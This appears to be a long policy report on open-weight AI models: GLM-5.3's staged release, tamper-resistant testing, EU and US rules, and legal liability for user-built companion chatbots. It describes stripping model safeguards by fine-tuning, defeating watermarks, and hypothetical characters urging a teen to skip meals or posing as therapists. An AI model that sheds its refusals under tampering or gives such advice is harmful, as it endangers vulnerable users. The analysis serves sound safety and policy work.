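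Other licences forbid particular uses, such as fraud. Criminals will ignore such a clause, though it may help a developer sue a company that sells a harmful app. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint guide from Z.ai and the Beijing group Concordia AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that use restrictions are often lost when someone alters a model and uploads the result. They also recommend publishing a safety filter along with the weights. Anyone can switch the filter off, but a musician whose character talks to teenagers would get one for free, and it would probably do more good than a licence clause he never reads.

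Hosting sites can remove altered models that break their rules, as Hugging Face did in 2022 with GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from an abusive message board. But removed files often reappear on other sites. After Civitai banned models of real people, users re-uploaded them to Hugging Face. Sites could catch more copies by comparing weights, since software can often infer which original model a variant came from. Developers can also hide a watermark in the weights. Tse and colleagues say people can defeat both methods with some effort.

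Even so, removal is worth doing, because most people who would misuse an altered model can't make one and may not know where else to look. But it can hurt honest uploaders whose work resembles a criminal's. A moderator who reads only the description could remove a model that a freelancer trained to explain how attacks on web shops work, so sites need an appeal process.

### What Z.ai's two-week delay achieved

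Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks. The company explained in the model card that the model's hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected" during later training. It planned to have selected security partners test the model first in controlled settings, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a repost of a Wired article.

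Z.ai also said it was strengthening the safeguards. Baptista and Chen list systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to make the model refuse malicious tasks. Only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions. On 28 August, Z.ai announced that the model could be downloaded, according to the Chinese news site IT之家, although noze dates the files to 25 August. Modified copies appeared within days.

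The delay did little to make the downloaded model safer. Request screening, monitoring and checks on users work only on a service that Z.ai runs. The refusal training is part of the weights, but Fasano and colleagues usually got past the model's safeguards with simple techniques. Two weeks of work may have improved the refusals somewhat. To show this, Z.ai would have to publish results from the same test run before and after that work.

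Defenders gained two weeks. On the day of the announcement, Z.ai launched a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws, and engineers at the hosting company Vercel tried the model on websites. Two weeks is long enough for a well-staffed company to find and fix some serious problems, but it's short compared with the lag of several months AISI measured between closed and open models.

A staged release is most useful if the developer is willing to cancel it. Z.ai said publication depended on finishing its safety assessments, but it had also announced roughly when it would release the weights. A team that found a serious problem on day twelve would have been under pressure to publish anyway. Outside government testers reported too late to inform the decision. CAISI, the US institute, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, and the Japanese institute published its own on 30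 October, according to 日本時事新聞. CAISI had finished assessing GLM-5.2 22 days after that model's release, so if Z.ai had delayed publication of GLM-5.3 by a month and given CAISI the weights at the start, an independent result might have been ready before publication.

The delay also seems not to have covered the whole model family. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that Z.ai had released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, while the main model's weights were still unreleased. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash almost five times as often as the main model, according to noze. A smaller model may be less capable of hacking, but a developer that delays one model for safety should explain why it doesn't need to delay the other.

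Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds before. His organisation later wrote the guide with Z.ai, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the precedent may matter more than the two-week delay itself. The delay barely affected small builders, since they could keep using GLM-5.2 in the meantime.

### Vetted access

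Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their best hacking models to approved organisations and decide how long the restrictions last. Z.ai objects that this leaves a few companies in control of tools that open-source projects and small security teams need. The objection has some force in the case of a freelancer who checks the security of web shops.

A developer could instead let only approved people download the weights. Meta tried this with the first Llama in February 2023, giving the weights to researchers who applied, but within about two weeks someone had posted them publicly. Because one careless recipient can expose the weights, vetting works best when the developer keeps them, or at least keeps the part of the model that contains the dangerous knowledge. Modular training might one day make that second option possible.

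### Where to draw the line

Applying the stricter measures to every model would burden many harmless releases, so someone has to decide which models are dangerous enough to need them. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer can publish a green model in full, provided its risk would stay acceptable even if someone maliciously altered it. A yellow model gets a staged or restricted release, and the developer suspends the release of a red model.

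Four things determine the zone:

- the settings in which people will use the model, and whether anyone there can supervise it
- who might misuse it, and with what skill and money
- what it can do once its safeguards are gone
- how well society can withstand the resulting harm

The first three together give a model's exposure, and the model crosses the threshold when this exceeds what society can absorb. The guide also recommends a lower threshold for open weights. An ability that is tolerable in a monitored service may be too dangerous in a file that anyone can change.

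The guide recommends an overall judgement and gives no numbers for combining the four. This is understandable, because nobody can yet convert a hacking score into expected damage, but it lets a developer with a finished model and impatient customers reach a convenient answer. The guide cites the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good staging but doesn't state which zone the model was in.

Another difficulty is that societies differ in resilience. The guide accepts that the same model could be above the threshold in one society and below it in another, but published weights reach both on the same day. A developer that sets the threshold with a bank's security team in mind will set it too high for a dental practice whose receptionist looks after the computers. It would be safer to base it on the weakest group that attackers are likely to target in large numbers.

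The guide would also reserve the heaviest testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones, with lighter measures for those well behind. This makes sense if defenders have already adapted to the closed models. But small increases can add up even if the lag stays the same, and Tse and colleagues ask developers to review the threshold periodically.

### Why testers need a tampered copy

A test of the model as released measures its willingness to help as well as its ability, and an attacker can change the willingness. The measure of dangerous capability that Dombrowski and colleagues devised, compliance multiplied by accuracy, shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose a regulator set the limit at 0.30 and tested two invented models:

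| Model | As released | After tampering raises compliance to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Knows 70% of the answers, complies with 5% of dangerous requests | 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035 | 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665 |
| Knows 30% of the answers, complies with 90% | 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27 | 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285 |

Both models pass as released, although the second appears nearly eight times as dangerous as the first. After tampering, the second still passes, but the first reaches more than twice the limit. A regulator who tested only the released versions would worry more about the second model and miss the risk of someone tampering with the first.

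For a realistic test, testers should remove the model's refusals and also train it on specialist material and give it tools, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. How far they should go depends on the attacker they have in mind. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and groups with resources like the original developer's. Tests should go beyond the first two groups, even though these are the most numerous, because a professional team can alter the model once and publish the result for everyone else.

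The guide also recommends that developers test again after any material change, including changes to the training done after the base model is built. GLM-5.3, for example, has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains in hacking ability came from later training, so a developer relying on GLM-5.2's test results would have missed them.

### Making the tests compulsory

Amodei wants governments to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, according to Axios. The company that profits from a release would then no longer decide whether it goes ahead. Every large developer might run a cheap screening test on its models. Independent testers would tamper with any model that came close to the threshold, and a public body would then decide whether its weights could be released. A developer whose model failed could still offer it as a monitored service.

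This seems the best of the stricter options for dangers like pandemic weapons, where a mistake would be severe and permanent. Testers could still miss an ability that nobody thought to look for, or a method of attack invented after the tests.

The burden on small builders depends on who has to submit a model for testing. If only the original developer has to, the potter waits a few weeks longer and may have to rent the strongest models instead of downloading them. If every fine-tuned version counted as a new model, testing the one tuned on her 500 customer replies would cost far more than her assistant is worth.

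### The EU's exemption and its limit

The EU's AI Act normally requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the models. Developers are exempt if they use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. A licence with conditions may not qualify, so the $10 billion clause could disqualify GLM-5.3 from the exemption.

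The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Gomes explains that the Act presumes this once training has taken more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then evaluate the model, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain its cybersecurity, even if the weights are free to download. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can now restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

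A business that alters someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. The Commission's guidelines put the line at about a third of the computing power that went into the original. A common estimate for the computing power that training takes is:

calculations = 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

If the potter fine-tunes Muse Glimmer with three passes through 500 examples of 500 tokens each, the training takes 6 × 30 billion × 750,000, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷, calculations. Under the guidelines, models start to count as general-purpose at around 10²³ training calculations. Even for a model that only just reached that threshold, a third of the original training calculations would be about 250,000 times what she used.

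She is therefore well below the rule's computing limit, but so is someone who fine-tunes a model to remove its safeguards. Gomes calls this a blind spot. Lowering the limit wouldn't help, because both jobs can take about the same amount of computing. The rule would have to depend on how a change affects the model, which means testing altered models. Nobody could test them all, but regulators could reasonably start with the versions that people download most.

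### What the US has done and what Congress proposes

The US relies on a voluntary arrangement. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework under which developers would give the government access to their leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Also in June, the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

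Thirty days would be long enough to test a tampered copy of a model, judging by CAISI's speed with GLM-5.2. However, ChinaTechNews said that how the framework would treat open models remained a big question, and a voluntary American scheme gives Z.ai no reason to take part.

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. For open weights, the timing of the block matters most, because an order issued after publication could stop American companies from hosting the model but couldn't recall copies already downloaded.

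Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. It fits open weights best of the three, because the government would decide while its decision could still have an effect. It could also delay harmless models if the regulator was slow or cautious. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its effect would depend largely on how early the regulator looked at a model and how willing it was to step in.

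The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could try tampering with a model months before its planned release. The draft would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. That could deter a developer from publishing weights if it had to answer for copies it can't monitor. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and open models could advance a long way in that time.

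### The argument over banning Chinese models

The success of Kimi K3 in July 2026 led some US officials to consider stricter measures. Axios reported that the administration weighed options including sanctions on Chinese labs accused of distilling American models. Like the signatories of the July letter, Amodei opposed a ban, mainly on the practical ground that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses."

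Gomes is right that a ban would mostly affect people who weren't misusing the model. The potter's hosting company would drop it the same week, while a criminal could download it from a site abroad. Gomes cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. He also describes a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of export-controlled chips before the US authorities dismantled it, and model weights are much easier to smuggle than chips.

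A ban might work better for other purposes. It could take American customers away from Chinese labs, and it would stop American companies from coming to depend on those labs. These trade and national security aims may be legitimate, but a government that pursued them should not expect small online shops to be hacked less often.

The debate hasn't led to a general ban. On 14 August Axios reported that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models, and in September some people in the field predicted a ban. Chinese models still topped OpenRouter's rankings in early December.

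The effect of a ban on small builders would depend largely on which models it covered. If it covered only Chinese models, they could switch to Muse Spark Open or gpt-oss and would mainly lose some choice and price competition. If it covered all open weights, the monthly bill for the startup with 5,000 shops could rise tenfold at the prices assumed earlier.

### When the weights come from another country

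GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 came from China, so no American testing law would have kept them off the internet. If the US held back its own open models while Chinese labs kept publishing, attackers would lose little and American builders would have fewer domestic models. This objection to testing laws, like Stoica's argument about restrictions on American developers, is strong only until an American model can do something that no downloadable model can. A domestic rule could then stop an American company from being the first to give that ability to everyone.

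Governments could also agree on tests. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the US and China would find this easier if both published leading open models, because each would then be giving up something comparable. Otherwise an American proposal could look like an excuse to hold back China's industry. He wants the US government to promise developers tens of billions of dollars, payable on delivery, for open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety. Gomes proposes an international body similar in role to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

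Open weights should be easier to inspect than closed ones. A developer about to release its weights loses little commercially by giving them to testers a month early. After publication, anyone can check that the public file matches the one the testers had and repeat the tests. Inspectors of a closed model would need continuing access to its weights, which are the company's most valuable secret.

If a model is good at hacking, an intelligence agency with early access could use the month to break into systems before their owners had the same tool. Z.ai might therefore not want to send its weights to the US government, nor Meta to the Chinese government. Each country could instead test its own developers' models by a shared method and publish the scores, which foreign testers would check after release. Those checks would expose a government that had cheated, but only after copies of the weights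 had spread.

Some of the groundwork for an agreement exists. The American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 together, and Japan's tested GLM-5.3 on its own. Tse and colleagues note that China's cybersecurity standards committee wants model developers and open-source communities to write shared rules on prohibited uses. But these government tests came after the weights were public, when a bad result could only serve as a warning. An agreement would have to give testers the power to make a developer delay a release. Z.ai has shown that a Chinese lab will accept a short delay it sets for itself, but it would be much harder for a lab to hold back a finished model because a foreign government's testers judged it too dangerous.

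## Who is legally responsible for an assistant that a user built

Suppose the musician's character tells a 15-year-old fan to skip meals, and she ends up in hospital. Her parents could try to sue the developer that trained the model, the platform that hosted the character or the musician who built it. The user is the victim here, but a user who harassed a classmate with a character could be at fault. Courts mostly have to divide the blame using laws written for cars, newspapers and shops. Since 2025, several governments have added rules for companion chatbots.

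### What the parents would have to prove

In the US, a product liability claim depends on whether a defect in a product caused the injury. Under strict liability, the parents don't have to show that anyone was careless. But American courts have generally not treated words and ideas as products, so the parents would have to point to a defect in the app rather than in what the character said.

To prove negligence, the parents would have to show that the defendant owed their daughter a duty of care, breached that duty and thereby caused her injury. A company that knows teenagers discuss self-harm with its characters would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. A musician who can't read his fans' conversations with his assistant would have a stronger argument that he couldn't have foreseen it.

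Consumer protection law covers deceptive or unfair business practices, and a state attorney general can often sue before anyone is hurt. A character that claims to be a licensed therapist is an obvious target. Privacy law can also apply. Italy fined the companion app Replika €5 million, partly over age checks (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*).

Causation is likely to be the hardest part of an injury claim to prove. The fan may have had an eating disorder before she first wrote to the character, and the defendants would argue that she did.

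The EU is making product liability claims easier to bring. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can be liable as if they had made it. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it probably protects a hobbyist who gives away a fine-tuned model, but not a musician who charges fans for access.

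### The ruling in Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known American ruling came in May 2025, in the case Megan Garcia brought after the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. The defendants had asked a federal judge in Florida to dismiss the case before trial. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the judge decided which claims could go ahead, not what had caused Setzer's death.

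Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because users have a right to receive the characters' words. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* notes precedents for this argument, in which courts dismissed similar claims against media companies, including some over a minor's suicide. The judge agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, but found that it hadn't explained why a language model's output counts as speech, and she was "not prepared to hold" at that point that it did.

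*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech group FIRE, calls this analysis cursory. The criticism is strongest for a character that somebody built to make a point, such as a parody of a politician, because its creator made expressive choices even though the model generated the words.

Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that, for product liability, the judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from its design rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged design faults included failing to confirm users' ages, giving them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and making characters imitate human mannerisms. Character.AI controlled all of these features, whoever wrote the persona, so this reasoning supports a claim against the platform more readily than one against the builder.

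The judge also let claims against Google proceed, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and helped build it into the app. The judge added that it wouldn't have been enough if the app had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. A developer that publishes weights falls somewhere between these two situations, since it supplies the actual component but doesn't help anyone build it into a product.

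Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the company, its two founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and four others. As a result, no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and other judges don't have to follow it. The law professor Eric Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this might give plaintiffs false hope.

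Kentucky sued Character Technologies the day after the settlement filing, in what Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls the first chatbot-harm case brought by a state. In May, Pennsylvania's medical board took action over a character that allegedly claimed to be a licensed doctor, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Makers of general assistants face similar claims. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports that a Canadian mother sued OpenAI in California over her daughter's death.

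### Why Section 230 fits badly

Section 230, a 1996 American law, shields websites from liability for what their users post. If someone libels a neighbour on a forum, the neighbour can sue the person who wrote the post but generally not the forum. The protection covers only information that somebody else provided, and anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information counts as one of its providers.

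A character's reply has at least three contributors. The builder wrote the persona, the user wrote the messages, and the model, usually run by the platform, generated the reply. A 2008 appeals court decision about the flatmate-finding site Roommates.com suggests how a court might separate their contributions. The site lost its immunity for discriminatory questions that it made users answer, but kept it for what they wrote in an open comment box.

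The persona form resembles the comment box. If a builder writes a welcome message in which the assistant claims to be a licensed psychologist, and the platform displays it unchanged, the platform has a good argument for immunity. That argument is much weaker if the model generates the claim itself after 50 messages, because the platform's system wrote the sentence. The Garcia ruling didn't resolve this question because the defendants relied on the First Amendment rather than immunity.

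The builder has no immunity for text he wrote, but that text may be harmless. In the Singapore audit described earlier, a character presented as a best friend did about as badly as a bully. If such a character gives a dangerous reply, the builder can argue that he didn't write it, and the platform can argue that it didn't choose the persona.

Britain's regulator, Ofcom, treats chatbots that users create and share as user-generated content under the Online Safety Act. The Act requires platforms that host user content to assess and reduce the risk of illegal material, so a platform gains little by blaming the user who built the chatbot.

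### Rules for companion chatbots

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship across conversations. Its duties fall on the "operator", whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in the state. On Character.AI, the operator is the company, not the user who wrote the persona. A musician who puts a character on his own website could be the operator.

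New York's law, in force since November 2025, is slightly narrower than California's. Its definition refers to remembering users and starting unprompted exchanges, while California's doesn't, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. The table's information on Oregon and Washington comes from Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026), except for Oregon's damages, which come from Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

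| Rules | Who is covered | Main duties | Penalties | Small firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbot platforms | Disclose AI if users could be misled; crisis protocol; break reminders for known minors every three hours | Injured users can claim $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher | No exemption |
| New York | Operators of AI companions | Disclose AI at the start and every three hours; crisis protocol | Up to $15,000 a day, sought by the attorney general | No exemption |
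| Oregon, from January 2027 | Operators of companions that remember users and raise emotional topics | Similar to California, plus further help if a crisis continues | Private suits, $1,000 per violation | No exemption by size |
| Washington, from January 2027 | Operators of companion chatbots | Disclose AI every three hours, hourly for minors; crisis protocol that includes eating disorders | Private suits under consumer protection law | No exemption by size |
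| China, draft of December 2025 | Providers of human-like AI services | Reminder after two hours; human takeover in a suicide crisis; guardian's consent for minors' emotional companions | Warnings, then suspension of the service | Security assessment mainly for services with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users |
| UK, Online Safety Act | Services where users share content, including chatbots they made | Assess risks; remove illegal content; protect children | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | Covered, with duties in proportion to size and risk |
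| Australia, industry codes from March 2026 | Online services, including companion chatbots | Keep children from sexual and self-harm material, with age checks where the risk is high | Up to A$49.5 million | Duties depend mainly on risk |

The British Act has a gap where a chatbot talks to one person and nobody shares anything. In February 2026 the UK government said it would close it.

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists 11 US states that had passed companion chatbot laws by mid-2026. Since July, Tennessee has banned AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that California's governor signed further bills in September, which include limits on chatbot sessions. Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* lists another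 Californian measure, Adam's Law, which will require risk assessments and independent child-safety audits from July 2027, with penalties of up to $15,000 for each intentional violation.

The audits look more useful than the reminders. A reminder every three hours, like Character.AI's two-hour limit, can come long after a conversation has turned dangerous, and many users already know they are talking to software. Crisis protocols address the danger more directly, but what they cover depends on their wording. Washington's law explicitly covers eating disorders, so it would apply more clearly than California's to a character that told a fan to skip meals.

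Flat damages also burden small creators more than large companies. If 50 Californian fans could each prove an injury from one violation, the musician would owe at least $50,000 plus the fans' legal fees, an amount that would be negligible for Meta.

### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they develop and approve AI characters, earn money from engagement and limit harm to children. The companies included Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study industries, so they didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. The FTC can still use what it learns in later cases.

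Two Senate bills introduced that autumn would clarify the law further. The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. The AI LEAD Act would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems, and a business that substantially modified a system could be liable as its developer. How courts interpret "substantially" would matter a great deal to builders, because even brief fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model stop refusing harmful requests.

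On 30 November, *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, was still calling for chatbot companies to have a legal duty of care.

### When a builder becomes a developer under EU law

The EU's AI Act has one set of duties for those who provide general-purpose models and another for those who provide or use finished AI systems. The first set applies to a builder only if their fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model, as described in the previous section. The potter's fine-tuning falls far below that threshold. If a builder can't find out or estimate how much computing the original training took, the threshold under the European Commission's guidelines is a third of 10²³ calculations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk.

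A builder who crossed the threshold would have to provide documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data only for the modification, not for the original model.

The duties for finished systems reach much smaller businesses. Since August 2026, a company that provides an AI system meant to talk to people must make sure those people know it is AI, unless that is obvious. It isn't obvious with a character that a musician builds to write like him. The maximum fine is again €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized firms it is whichever is lower. A studio with a turnover of €80,000 could therefore be fined at most €2,400.

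### The ban on nudification apps

On 2 December 2026 the EU began applying a ban on AI "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Both are on the AI Act's list of prohibited practices, which carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. For small firms, the lower of the two figures applies.

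Publishing such an app as open source is no defence, because the Act's open-source exemptions don't cover prohibited practices. The Act is less clear about someone who uploads only an add-on that makes an image model depict a particular woman, since it distinguishes models and their parts from finished systems. It also imposes no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so making such images at home for personal use is a matter for national criminal law. In the US, the Take It Down Act of 2025 instead makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI fakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

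### What the potter has to do

The potter's assistant answers questions about bowls, so most companion chatbot laws don't apply to it. California exempts bots used only for customer service. Washington's exemption is narrower, because a customer-service bot loses it if it sustains a relationship across conversations and is likely to provoke emotional responses. Suppose the potter gives the assistant a memory, and it starts asking a regular customer how she is coping since her husband died. This might increase sales, but the assistant could then count as a companion. IAPP's *A View from DC* warns that companies using chatbots to build brand loyalty may end up operating companion chatbots.

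If she sells to EU customers, she should tell them that they are talking to AI. One line above the chat window is enough. On Instagram, Meta would provide the system and could add the line for her. With the API version or the one in her studio, she offers the assistant under her own name, so she is responsible for adding the line.

She is also likely to be responsible for what the assistant tells customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The damages were only about C$650, but a potter whose assistant wrongly tells a customer that a glaze is safe for food could face a much larger claim.

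Privacy suits are another risk. Some American plaintiffs argue that a shop which passes chat messages to an outside AI company is letting a third party eavesdrop. JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* reports 30 such wiretap cases in 2025, up from two in 2021. Her notice could mention that an outside company processes the messages. Running the model in her studio would remove the outside company, but she would then be the only business a customer could easily sue if the assistant gave dangerous advice. She should also check her insurance, because American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI claims since January 2026.

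### Who can prevent the harm, and who can pay

One way to divide responsibility is to ask who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested a test for negligence that lawyers still use. In its modern form, failing to take a precaution is negligent if:

cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Testing a character in 120 simulated conversations would cost a platform about $6, on the earlier estimate. If the test lowers the chance of a $5 million injury by one in 100,000, it is worth $50, so the platform should run it. Reading 120 conversations himself, at four minutes each, would take the musician eight hours, worth $200 at $25 an hour. On these invented numbers, he wouldn't be negligent for leaving the testing to the platform. But deleting a character's false claim to be a therapist takes him no effort, so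 he should be responsible if he leaves it in.

This suggests that platforms should be mainly responsible for age checks, crisis responses and what they recommend, and that builders should be responsible for what they deliberately write. A user who tricks a character into helping him harass someone should answer for the harassment. The developer of a closed model can also fix dangerous behaviour after release. The developer of an open-weight model is better judged on what it did before release, such as testing a tampered copy. Making it liable for every later use would probably stop the release of many small, harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

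The party best placed to prevent harm may be unable to compensate the people harmed. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that Character Technologies owes more than $50 million. The two winning bids in its bankruptcy, including $20 million from Disney for a licence and certain legal claims, total a little over $52 million. According to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wants to sell its assets free of existing claims as far as the law allows. Families with unresolved claims may therefore have to share the proceeds with other creditors and be unable to pursue the new owner.

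The sale could also weaken prevention. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) warns that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on teenagers' chats. The states want any buyer to accept conditions, including proper age checks and the removal of characters posing as doctors, therapists or lawyers.

Governments could require large companion platforms to carry liability insurance, as many do for drivers. Insurers would then have a reason to demand independent audits and charge more for dangerous products. A threshold based on the number of users, like the one for security assessments in China's draft, would spare the musician the cost of a policy. He would still have to disclose that the character is AI, refer fans in crisis to help and avoid claiming false credentials.

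If a hobbyist uses a downloaded model to run a character for strangers and it harms someone, insurance for large platforms wouldn't help the victim. The hobbyist controls everything a platform would control but may have no insurance and few assets, so the victim could win in court and still collect almost nothing.
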